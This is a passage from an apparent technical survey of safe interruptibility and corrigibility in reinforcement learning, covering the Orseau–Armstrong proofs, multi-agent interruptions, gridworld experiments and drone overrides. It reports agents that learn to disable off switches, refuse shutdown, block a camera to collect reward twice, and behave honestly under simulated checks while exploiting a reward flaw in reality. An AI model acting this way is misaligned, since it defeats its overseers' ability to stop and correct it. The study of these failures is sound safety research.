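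Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead remove the paths that run through later time steps. They train an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They use diagrams to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on those of the current step. In a gridworld, an agent given ordinary training learned to block a camera and then collect the same kind of reward twice, but a MONA agent did not. They warn that a MONA agent can still gain by manipulating whoever gives the approval, and that a model may pursue such strategies for reasons that do not come from its reinforcement learning.

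In the corridor, a MONA agent would compare 0 plus the approval for Direct with −1 plus the approval for Detour. It takes Direct unless the overseer rates Detour more than 1 point higher, and an overseer who understands what the button does presumably would not. But the overseer has to judge the plan rather than its results, because the *MONA* experiments showed that the unwanted strategies can return when approval depends on observed outcomes. If the corridor's overseer approved each route according to the reward that usually followed, Direct would score 0 + 5 = 5 and Detour −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent would press the button again.

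## What safe interruptibility requires of a learning rule

An agent with no incentive to avoid overrides may still fail to learn its task, for instance because its supervisor never lets it try the best action. Safe interruptibility also requires the agent to eventually learn the policy that would be best if there were no interruptions.

### The definition

Orseau and Armstrong compare the agent's own policy, π, with π*, the best policy for the task without interruptions. Let h_t be everything the agent has done and observed up to step t, including the times when it obeyed an interruption. Let V(π, h_t) be the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on if it follows π and nobody interrupts it again. The policy π is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, with probability 1,

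V(π*, h_t) − V(π, h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

This must hold for every trigger and every interruption policy, even a foolish or malicious one. For each combination, there must be a schedule in which θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, rises to 1.

The weak version requires only that the average gap disappears:

(1/t) Σ_k [ V(π*, h_k) − V(π, h_k) ] → 0, where k runs from 1 to t

An agent that makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on can meet the weak version but not the strong one. It makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps, and the share of steps with mistakes keeps falling, but the mistakes never stop.

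Both policies start from the same interrupted history. If an operator has just driven the warehouse robot indoors, we compare how well the robot would do from there with how well the best policy would do. The reward the robot lost through the interruption doesn't count.

This way of comparing policies makes sense when some mistakes are permanent, but it can give odd results. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), who introduced the two notions of optimality that Orseau and Armstrong build on, point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent counts as optimal once it has entered a "hell" state with no way out, because the best policy would be stuck there too. For the same reason, a robot can meet the definition after an interruption policy has driven it into a canal. Meeting the definition shows what the agent has learned but doesn't show that the interruptions were a good idea.

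### Why the policy that earns most can fail

The best uninterrupted policy passes the test because its gap is always zero, but the policy that earns the most reward under interruption may fail. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with the two-state task in which Sarsa learned to stay in the first state. Moving to the second state is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 once θ reaches 0.5, so an agent that maximises the reward it receives stays in the first state, which is worth 1.8.

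Nobody ever interrupts this agent, because it never enters the second state. But the best uninterrupted policy from its current state is still worth 2, so the gap is 0.2 at every step. The average gap is therefore also 0.2, so the agent fails even the weak version. An agent that meets the weak version would move to the second state, accept the interruptions and earn less.

### Exploring while the stop button works

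An agent can learn the value of an action only by trying it, and two changes during training reduce its chances to do so. The agent has to gradually stop making random moves so that it eventually acts on what it has learned, and θ has to rise so that the stop button becomes reliable. If either change happens too quickly, the agent may never learn the values of some actions.

Take a state with four actions in which somebody always presses stop. Let n be the number of times the agent has visited the state. It makes a random move with probability ε = 1/√n and obeys the interruption with probability θ = 1 − 1/√n. Now consider an action that is neither the agent's current favourite nor part of the interruption policy. To execute it, the agent has to disregard the interruption, make a random move, and draw that action out of the four:

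1/√n × 1/√n × 1/4 = 1/(4n)

After 10,000 visits to a state, the agent obeys 99% of interruptions. On each visit, it has a 1 in 40,000 chance of trying a given action that is neither its favourite nor the interruption policy's. This is the minimum for any action, since the agent tries those two more often.

The probability shrinks slowly enough that the sum 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12 + … grows without limit. Orseau and Armstrong use this fact and the Borel–Cantelli lemma to conclude that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ both fell as 1/n instead, the probability would be 1/(4n²). Those terms add up to only about 0.41, and the agent would have a 64% chance of never trying the action.

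An agent can try an action infinitely often and still try it very rarely. Under the square-root schedule, the agent tries the action 2.4 times on average in its first 10,000 visits, and it would need about 10¹⁷ visits to average ten tries.

This exploration requires the agent to ignore the stop button some of the time. It ignores about 199 of the first 10,000 interruptions. The button is least reliable at the start, when the agent has learned least, because θ is 0 on the first visit and reaches 0.9 only after 100 visits. Orseau and Armstrong's result also allows θ = 1 − 0.1/√n. The agent then obeys 90% of the time from the first visit and ignores only about 20 of the first 10,000 interruptions, but it tries actions the operator would stop a tenth as often. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a schedule based on total time works, with ε = 1/log t and θ = 1 − 1/log t, but it is slower, and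 obedience reaches only 93% after a million steps.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) showed in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it can if the agent never stops exploring. In that case, θ = 1 − c/n is slow enough for any c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the agent ignores only about five of the first 10,000 interruptions. The drawback is that the agent never fully settles on the best policy. Åslund and colleagues want some lasting randomness anyway, because an attacker could use false traffic reports to lead a self-driving car into an ambush if the car always took the route that looked best. Since fully random moves would include driving off a cliff, they recommend methods that make the worst-looking actions extremely unlikely.

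These schedules work because the agent's design limits how often an interruption takes effect. For overrides in general, Langlois and Everitt warn that no exploration rule is guaranteed to work. Random moves don't help if the supervisor blocks them all.

The proofs also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A stop button that stays broken violates this assumption, because the agent can never return to the states in which it worked. An exploring agent will break such a button by accident. In the corridor, suppose the agent prefers Direct but makes a random move at Start with probability 1/√n in episode n. It will still take Detour, and so disable the override, about 99 times in the first 10,000 episodes. This does no lasting harm because the override is back on at the start of each episode. But if taking Detour once disabled the override for good, the agent would probably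 end its own supervision early in training without any incentive to do so.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) limits the approach more broadly, to cases where the state includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. The restriction on signals seems too strict, because Åslund and colleagues treat an interruptible state as two states that differ only in whether somebody has sent the signal, and Q-learning can keep separate values for each. The restriction on the agent is harder to lift, because the proofs take θ and the learning rule as given and so do not cover an agent that can rewrite either.

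### From correct values to safe interruptibility

If the agent explores enough, whether it is safely interruptible depends on its update rule. Q-learning, as shown earlier, learns the correct values for the uninterrupted task. As its random moves fade out, its own policy picks the best action in every state. The gap therefore shrinks to zero whatever state the interruptions leave the agent in, so Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The same argument applies to Virtual Sarsa because it converges to the same values.

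Standard Sarsa fails because it learns the values of the interrupted policy, so in the two-state task its gap remains 0.2. More exploration would not help, because the agent's values are already accurate for that policy.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this guarantee "algorithm-specific and asymptotic". It notes that the guarantee applies to the policy an agent reaches in the limit, whereas people deploy agents after finite training. The 10¹⁷ visits in the example above suggest how large the difference can be, though an agent has much more room to explore if its operator interrupts less often.

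### An agent for every computable environment

Tables of Q-values only suit tasks with a limited number of states, so Orseau and Armstrong also prove a theorem about an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer program could generate. They offer it as a counterexample to the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

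The agent, which no real computer could run, is a modified version of one that Lattimore and Hutter defined. It has a list of all these environments, assumes it is in the first one that fits its whole history, and follows the best policy for that environment. It occasionally takes a burst of random actions that might prove the assumption wrong.

In the original design, a burst begins at step t with probability 1/t and lasts for log t steps. Interruptions would cut so many bursts short that θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), reaching 62% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong start bursts more often, with a probability of about 1/(2√t), so θ can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), reaching 93% after a million steps.

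The proof has to show that the agent's assumption becomes good enough and that the agent acts on it most of the time. When an observation contradicts the assumed environment, the agent moves down the list. It never moves past the true environment, because no observation can contradict that one, so it eventually stops there or at an earlier environment.

Suppose the agent stops at a wrong environment whose policy keeps falling short of the best one by some fixed amount. Each time it does, some action sequence of limited length would expose the error. The bursts grow longer without limit, and the chances of completing such a sequence without interruption add up to infinity, so the agent eventually completes one and moves on. This contradicts the assumption that it had stopped.

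The bursts also take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. In the first million steps, the agent starts about 1,000 bursts of at most 14 steps each, so they account for no more than about 1.4% of those steps.

The theorem sets no limit on how long this learning takes. Suppose the agent has four actions, only one sequence of ten actions exposes the error, and an operator presses stop at every step. Around step one million, a burst has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of completing the sequence.

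This agent satisfies only the weak version of safe interruptibility. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that a policy that makes no random choices cannot be strongly optimal in all these environments. In their example, the action Up always pays 0.5 and Down pays nothing, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of Down choices. But in another environment, which the agent cannot tell apart from the first, a long enough run of Down unlocks a reward of 1 per step forever, and the agent never discovers it.

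They also proved that no policy a computer can run is even weakly optimal in all of these environments. For any such policy, there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Inq, which explores at random and is strongly optimal when the discount factor is constant. But the paper proves that this much exploration is dangerous. Unless some course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever, then for any given event, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. For example, such an agent will eventually destroy itself or become too limited to do so.

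The event in Cohen and colleagues' theorem could also be the permanent destruction of the agent's stop button. The theorem assumes that nobody interrupts the agent, so it does not apply directly to Orseau and Armstrong's agent. But that agent also has to keep exploring, and safe interruptibility does not prevent it from breaking the button by accident.

### A condition on each update

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a definition that does not mention a best policy. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning often never settles. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. There must be a schedule for θ that rises to 1 while the agents still try everything infinitely often. And each update must satisfy

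P(new Q-values | old Q-values, state, action, θ) = P(new Q-values | old Q-values, state, action)

If we already know the old Q-values, the state and the action, knowing how often the agents obey interruptions does not help us predict the update.

To meet this condition, El Mhamdi and colleagues use what they call a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if its formula does not contain θ and the data it uses do not depend on θ, given the state, the executed action and the Q-values. Q-learning is neutral. For example, if the agent executed Wait in the corridor, the reward and the next state are the same whether or not a supervisor forced that action. Sarsa is not neutral if its data include the next executed action, because a higher θ makes that action more likely to come from the interruption policy. It becomes neutral if the next action comes from the agent's own policy.

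By this test, Q-learning is not neutral if the engineer logs proposed actions, because the average reward for proposing Go then depends on how often the supervisor forces Wait. Two-step Q-learning is not neutral even if the engineer logs executed actions, because its target includes the reward for the next executed action.

A rule that never changes any Q-value is neutral, but it learns nothing. Interruptions can also make the agents update some Q-values more often than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that when learning has several possible end points, this can bias it towards one of them. A single Q-learning agent doesn't have this problem, because its equation has only one solution.

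### Several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem of several learners with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam's car is in front, and Bob's car cannot overtake it. Each car earns a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the small penalty reduces its reward less than Adam's braking does.

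Adam's controls still work, but he is now afraid to use them. He can't safely slow down for snow. Bob never interrupted his own car, so its behaviour comes entirely from interruptions to Adam's. A learning rule that only handles a car's own interruptions correctly would not prevent this.

One solution is for each agent to observe what all the others did and to keep a Q-value for every combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents are dynamically safely interruptible if they use a neutral rule and explore enough. This works because, for a given combination, the reward and the next state do not depend on who or what chose each action. But the tables quickly become very large, since ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every state. If agents choose their actions by predicting the others' strategies, interruptions can also still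 influence them through those predictions.

Exploration also becomes harder, because some combinations occur only if every agent ignores an interruption and moves at random at the same step. Suppose m agents use the same schedule, with ε and 1 − θ falling as the same power of n. To keep the probability of such a combination from falling faster than 1/n, both must fall no faster than 1/n^(1/(2m)). At that rate, after 10,000 visits, each of two agents would obey 90% of interruptions, but each of ten agents would obey only 37%. The published version of this schedule uses 1/n^(1/m), which falls too fast, but the paper's other schedule, based on log t, works for any number of agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such slow schedules are meant for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

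In practice, agents often learn only about their own actions and treat other agents as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a small matching game to show that Q-learning fails the test when agents learn this way. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. An operator constantly tries to interrupt both agents, to make A choose 0 and B choose 1.

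Suppose B currently prefers 1. When A plays 0, they match only if B disregards the interruption and randomly picks 0, which happens with probability (1 − θ)ε/2. If a tenth of B's moves are random (ε = 0.1), playing 0 earns A a reward in 5% of cases without interruptions, but in only 0.5% when θ is 0.9. A's update for the same action therefore depends on θ, even though Q-learning is a neutral rule.

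If θ stayed at 0.9, B would play 1 at least 90% of the time, so A would learn to prefer 1. A would play 0 at least 90% of the time, so B would learn to prefer 0. Each agent would have adapted to the other's interruptions. Once the interruptions stopped, A would play 1 and B would play 0, and they would match only when one of them made a random move. Without interruptions, they would normally have learned to match.

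The proposed fix is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was following its interruption policy, and to discard the steps on which one was. In the remaining steps of the matching game, B follows its own policy. If B prefers 1, playing 0 earns A a reward 5% of the time, whatever θ is. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this fix makes agents with a neutral rule dynamically safely interruptible even if they observe only their own actions. In the driving example, Bob's car would no longer learn from the steps on which Adam braked, so following too closely would bring only the penalty.

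The repair can discard most of the data. If the operator tries to interrupt both agents at every step and each obeys 90% of the time, only 1% of the steps remain.

### When discarding data creates bias

Discarding interrupted steps works here because whether an agent obeys depends on the state and on a random draw made before the environment responds. Among steps with the same state and actions, the interrupted ones therefore turn out no better or worse on average than the others. Removing them leaves the agent with less data but does not bias the averages.

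This is no longer true if people interrupt because of how an action turned out. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note cited by Orseau and Armstrong and by El Mhamdi and colleagues, gives an example. An agent can choose action a, worth γ/3, or action b, worth γ/2. Action a leads by chance to either a good state, which leads to a reward of 2/3, or a bad one. Whenever the agent lands in the bad state, an operator interrupts it and an engineer deletes the whole episode.

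All the remaining episodes with action a reach the good state, so the agent estimates that a is worth 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, this estimate is 0.6, although the true value of a is 0.3. The agent therefore prefers a to b, which is worth 0.45, and learns to choose the action that leads to interruptions. More data would not correct the error, which can persist even if the operator occasionally does not interrupt.

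Bias can also arise if the operator reacts to what an agent is about to do. Suppose the operator in the matching game interrupts B only when B is about to play 1. In the remaining steps, B always plays 0, so A learns that 0 always earns a reward. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the trigger depends only on the state, so their proof does not cover this case.

An engineer could keep every episode and reweight it to correct for the interruptions. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that this can fail even if the agent experiences every possible episode infinitely often. In his example, the policy being evaluated chooses between rewards of −1 and −3 with equal probability, so its value is −2. An interruption forces the agent to choose −3. In episode n, the agent ignores the interruption with probability 1/(n log n).

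The reward of −1 becomes very rare, and each time it occurs, its episode gets a weight of n log n. If it occurs in episode one million, that weight is about 13.8 million, while all the earlier episodes with a reward of −3 have a combined weight of about half a million. The estimate then drops to around −15 if the engineer divides by the number of episodes, or jumps to around −1 if the engineer divides by the total weight. This keeps happening, so neither estimate settles at −2. Both converge if θ rises more slowly, as 1 − 1/log n.

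Q-learning avoids this problem because it keeps a separate estimate for each action, so a rare action needs no extra weight. A single Q-learning agent also doesn't have to discard any data, as long as the log records the action it executed.

That advantage depends on storing each state's estimates separately in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest training it more often on steps that come long after the last interruption, but they did not test this.

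## Experiments with interrupted agents

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table of values and endless exploration and training. Leike and colleagues tested whether the predicted differences also appear in neural networks that train for a limited time. They built a set of gridworlds, small floor plans where an agent moves one cell at a time. Two of these, one with an off switch and the other with a flask of whisky, concern modified actions. In both, reaching the goal adds 50 points and ends the episode, each step subtracts 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

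### The off-switch grid

The agent must go through a narrow corridor to reach the goal. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A button off the main path disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. An uninterrupted agent therefore earns 42 on the direct route and 38 on the route past the button.

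An agent that gets stuck loses 1 point on each of the 100 steps and never reaches the goal. The direct route earns ½ × 42 + ½ × (−100) = −29 on average, while the route past the button earns 38. Leike and colleagues still wanted the agent to take the direct route. They measured safety with a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only episodes without an interruption, and the direct route scores 4 points higher on it.

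Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is an on-policy method that learns from five executed steps at a time. Rainbow builds on Q-learning and learns from a store of its 10,000 most recent steps. Both used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained each agent for 1 million steps with each of 20 random seeds, then dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

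A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow took the direct route and ignored the interruptions, even though this lowered its reward by an average of 67 points per episode.

This result depended on Rainbow recording the executed action. When the agent proposed moving left, the interruption made it move up instead, which kept it in the same place, and Rainbow recorded "up".

In an experiment by Möhn, the interruption was an event in the environment. A program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ended with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Training with interruptions shifted the cart's average position to the left, from −0.06 to −0.12 under a multi-step version of Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 under Q-learning. The theory predicts the shift under Q-learning, which has no protection against this kind of interruption. But the evidence is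 weak. Möhn's first attempt gave different numbers on every run, and even ten times as much data left Möhn with "more questions than answers".

A more recent experiment supports the A2C result. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, an actor-critic agent has to cross a tile that requests shutdown 90% of the time. The agent can press a button that disables the tile, or it can refuse the request. When this was the only active shutdown tile, 86% of 64 trained agents refused and 8% accepted. Among agents that had no option to refuse, 80% pressed the button. However, the agents had first practised on 512 episodes of efficient routes, some of which passed the button, and they always refused shutdown during that practice. The experiment therefore shows which habits further training preserved, but it is weaker evidence of whether an agent would discover them alone.

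Rainbow's indifference also did not extend to other kinds of supervision. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, visible to the agent, and penalizes it 30 points for taking a shortcut. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Q-learning treats the penalty like any other reward, whereas an override changes only which action the agent executes.

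Leike and colleagues treat their grids as minimal checks. An algorithm that disables the off switch here is unlikely to leave it alone in a more complicated environment, so A2C's failure is evidence about larger systems. Rainbow's success is weaker evidence, because up to five of its twenty runs could have failed without affecting the published averages, and because a larger network might generalise differently from interrupted states.

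The grid also cannot show why an agent behaves well. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the grids without explaining the rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.3 on the hidden safety score, close to the 42 that the direct route earns. In its written reasoning, the model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile on purpose and, when the tile stopped it, concluded that it had picked the object up. A model that understood what the tile did might have behaved differently.

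### The whisky grid

In the second grid, a flask of whisky stands between the agent and a pile of gold. Drinking earns 5 points, but from then on 90% of the agent's moves are random. The agent can observe whether it has drunk, so it can keep separate estimates for its drunk and sober states.

Walking around the flask takes 6 steps and earns 44. The path through the flask is two steps shorter and includes 5 points for drinking, so it would earn 51 if drinking didn't affect the agent's movement. But after drinking, the agent chooses only a tenth of its moves and makes the rest at random. A quarter of the random moves happen to go in the intended direction, so about a third of all its moves do. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* puts the actual return from drinking at about 1.

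Rainbow drank the whisky when it used its usual update but walked around the flask when it used Sarsa's. The whisky raises an agent's rate of random moves. A2C has no separate rate of this kind, so Leike and colleagues did not run it on this grid.

Ignoring disruptions to its actions thus helped Rainbow in the off-switch environment and hurt it in the whisky environment. Its value estimates did not account for interruptions, so it left the off switch alone. They also did not account for the random actions it would take after drinking, so it drank the whisky.

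Three-step returns also made Rainbow avoid the whisky. To see why, suppose a drunk agent moves right, towards the gold, and then stumbles left twice. A one-step update for the move right uses the best estimate in the next cell, so the stumbles don't affect it. They lower only the estimates for moving left, which the agent would not choose anyway. A three-step update for the same move includes both stumbles and uses the best estimate in the cell where the agent ends up. The estimate for moving right therefore falls, and so does the value of being drunk.

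Leike and colleagues turned multi-step returns off for all their reported results, so they did not test whether Rainbow would press the button with them on. The most practical lesson of the two grids for larger systems is probably to check whether multi-step returns are on, because an algorithm's name doesn't show this.

### Four algorithms on the same grids

Rainbow may have behaved differently with Sarsa's update because the update is on-policy or because it uses the executed next action. Langlois and Everitt could separate these explanations by running Virtual Sarsa on both grids, alongside Q-learning, Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy UH-CMA-ES.

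The experiments used tables instead of neural networks, with a separate entry for each combination of position and button or whisky status. They also used a smaller whisky grid, 4 × 2 cells instead of 6 × 3, to make learning easier. Random moves do less harm on a smaller grid, so the experiments biased them, with 80% of a drunk agent's random moves going left or down, away from the gold. A drunk agent that chose to go right did so only 19% of the time.

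| Algorithms | Off-switch grid | Whisky grid |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Avoid the button | Head for the flask |
| Empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES | Head for the button | Avoid the flask |

Rainbow avoided the whisky because its update used the next action that was actually executed. Being on-policy cannot be the reason, since Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and behaved like Q-learning on both grids.

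Every algorithm got one grid right and the other wrong. Langlois and Everitt proposed a remedy for Q-learning, which is to log the interruption as a replaced action and the drunken moves as environment events, but they did not test it.

The table records only each final policy's most likely first move, towards the button or flask or away from it. Langlois and Everitt had planned to shrink the step size with every update, so that each estimate would be the average of all its past targets. On the off-switch grid, these averages corrected extremely slowly because they included many early targets from before the agent had learned how bad it was to be stuck. The researchers therefore kept the step size at 0.1 on this grid.

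With a fixed step size, estimates never fully settle. Individual runs switched back and forth between the two routes, and Virtual Sarsa's average probability of pressing the button rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think this rise is an artefact of the fixed step size. That seems plausible, because the direct route is only 4 points better in the task without interruptions, so a little noise could make the other route look better. A larger system that learns continually would also need a step size that doesn't shrink to zero, so it could have the same problem. Even if its algorithm created no incentive to press the button, the agent might still press it occasionally because two estimates are close.

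The paper gives the number of runs as 15 in one place and 10 in another, and the number of training steps as both 100 million and 10 million. Whichever figures are correct, the pattern in the table agrees with the theory and with Leike and colleagues' results for Q-learning and Sarsa.

### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

An off switch in a corridor reacts to where the agent is. Langlois and Everitt also tested their supervisor who reacts to the agent's policy. Whenever the agent enters reality (Real), this supervisor runs its policy in simulation (Sim) and forces it to abort if the policy exploits the reward function's flaw there. The agent first chooses between Sim and Real, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It then completes the task honestly, exploits the flaw, or aborts:

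| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the reward table and the 10% slip.

| Algorithm | First choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
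| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest completion, for comparison | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value choosing Real at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, which is what it would earn if nobody intervened. The supervisor catches them every time they reach Real, so they actually earn 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learns that entering Real leads to a forced abort, but it never learns that the aborts are connected to its own behaviour in Sim, so it stays in Sim and exploits the flaw for 1 point.

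The evolution strategy does make that connection, because it compares whole policies. It learned to complete the task in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. This disguise lowers the average reward by just 0.1, because completing the task in Sim loses the agent 1 point and it lands there by accident in only 10% of episodes.

Training moved the value learners away from good behaviour. All three started out choosing Real and completing the task honestly because of how the code broke ties between equal estimates, and they earned close to 2. As their estimates improved, they switched to policies that earned less. An engineer who watched only the reward curve might conclude that the algorithm was broken, although it was converging as proved.

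Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are nevertheless "arguably the most preferable agents". Both exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor finds out that the reward function is wrong and can fix it. The evolution strategy's agent collects the most reward but passes every test, so the supervisor has no reason to suspect anything. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise.

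The argument is convincing as long as somebody is testing the agent. Like the other agent, the Q-learning agent would exploit the flaw in the real world as soon as the supervisor stopped checking. It is safer only because it doesn't adapt its behaviour to the check. An agent that the supervisor had to stop on nearly every attempt would also be unsafe if aborting a real task were itself dangerous.

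How far the result extends to larger systems depends partly on how they learn. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms to find its disguise, even with only three decisions to make. Langlois and Everitt did not run REINFORCE on this task, but its update rule suggests that it would not find the disguise. It would adjust its behaviour in Sim using only episodes from Sim, where exploiting always scores 1 point more than completing. It would therefore learn to exploit in Sim, encounter aborts in Real, and probably end up avoiding Real as Empirical Sarsa does.

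That reasoning assumes separate parameters for each state. In a large network, what the agent learns in one situation affects its behaviour in others, so the disguise may or may not appear. The agent is also told whether it is in the simulation. A more capable system would have to work this out from its surroundings, and the experiment gives no evidence about how hard that would be.

### Handing control back to an agent with memory

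The agents in these tests choose each action based on what they currently observe, or at most on the last few steps. Many practical systems also need memory, and an override can disrupt it even if the agent has no incentive to avoid overrides. Conrad and colleagues studied this with a simulated drone that had already finished training, so it could no longer learn from interruptions.

The drone flies across a square 20 metres wide at constant speed and can only steer. Ten other aircraft move around it. It observes at most the three nearest, and its measurements of them are noisy and sometimes out of date. It can observe its destination for five time steps, but not for the next forty. A policy without memory succeeded in only about 10% of training flights, even with just three other aircraft. The standard policy therefore has a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations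 from one step to the next.

To measure the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues flew each scenario twice with the same starting positions and the same random events. The drone flew itself throughout the first flight. In the second, a supervisor took over for 10 or 20 steps (one or two seconds) and handed control back. They ran 500 pairs for each combination of supervisor, starting time and duration. They excluded pairs in which either drone crashed during the override or within 15 steps of its end, to avoid blaming the policy for a supervisor's bad flying.

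Even competent supervisors caused some failures. When the supervisor took over for 20 steps and held the drone on a straight course, about 23% of the interrupted flights failed but would have succeeded without the interruption. The figure was 30% when the supervisor steered the drone towards trouble. One long override was worse than several short ones. In a separate test, a single 20-step override caused 48% of flights to fail in this way, compared with about 30% for four five-step overrides.

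An override also moves the drone somewhere it would not have gone, which could explain the failures without any damage to its memory. To test this, Conrad and colleagues took the uninterrupted flight and, at the moment when control would have returned, replaced the drone's memory with the one from the interrupted flight, leaving its position and observations unchanged. Collisions still rose by 4.6%, so the altered memory is harmful in itself, though the change of position matters too. The disruption can then continue, because a drone with an altered memory steers differently and so receives different observations, which alter its memory further.

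Wiping the memory after each override made collisions more frequent because it also erased information the drone still needed. Giving the policy information about the override helped. Conrad and colleagues designed three networks that also receive the policy's last proposed action and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. The networks differ in how they combine these inputs with the drone's observations.

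The standard policy collided after 15% of overrides in cases where the uninterrupted drone did not. The new designs reduced this to between 4% and 6%, with the best one cutting it by 74%. With the best design, 69% fewer otherwise successful flights failed, and none of the three new designs flew worse when nobody intervened. The standard policy had trained with the same interruptions but without the extra signal that somebody else was steering, so much of the improvement may come from that signal, regardless of the network's details.

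The gains varied more between designs when the supervisor reacted to danger. When it took over every time another aircraft came within 2 metres, about 24% of otherwise successful flights failed under the best design and about 47% under the worst. Conrad and colleagues also had a human operator interrupt 40 flights for each design. About 65% of otherwise successful flights failed with the standard policy, compared with between 21% and 25% with the new ones. This result is encouraging but preliminary, given the single operator and small number of flights.

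The simulation is two-dimensional, with simplified sensors and traffic, so its collision rates are not estimates for real drones. The mechanism should apply more generally, as Conrad and colleagues suggest, because any agent that relies on its own history may misread the parts when someone else was acting. A learning rule can be safely interruptible and still allow this error. Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions during training from distorting the policy the agent eventually learns, but it doesn't ensure that the policy works from the state and memory left by an override, which a supervisor also needs when handing back control.

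## Robots that learn from human overrides

People who supervise a robot often take the controls because it is making a mistake. A learning rule that disregards overrides ignores this information. Roboticists often want the robot to learn from each override instead, so that the person has less to correct next time. Learning from overrides is especially useful for tasks such as unfolding a cloth, where it is hard to write a reward function but easy to see when the robot is going wrong.

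Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, describe the data that such a system records. Five times a second, theirs stores

(s, a_n, a_h, I, s′)

Here, s is the state, a_n is the robot's proposed action, a_h is the person's action (empty if nobody intervened), I is 1 during an override and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. If a delivery robot heading for a box proposes to drive straight on and the person steers left, the record contains both actions. The engineer no longer has to choose which one to log, but still has to decide how each one should change the policy.

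### Imitating the correction

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy the person. For each overridden step, it minimises

−log π(a_h | s)

This makes the robot more likely to steer left near the box. The formula treats each step separately and does not include later rewards or overrides, so a robot trained only this way has no incentive to seek or avoid situations in which the person takes over. But it learns nothing from the steps on which the person leaves it alone, and it copies the person's bad corrections along with the good ones.

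Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also use the steps without an override. They assume that people compare the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and step in with probability

Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

The action a_r is the one the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, and a result of 0 gives 50%. If the person's action is worth 5, the robot's expected action is worth 3 and the effort is 1, the person steps in 84% of the time. If the expected action is worth 4.5 instead, this falls to 31%. A step without an override therefore suggests that the robot was doing almost as well as the person would have.

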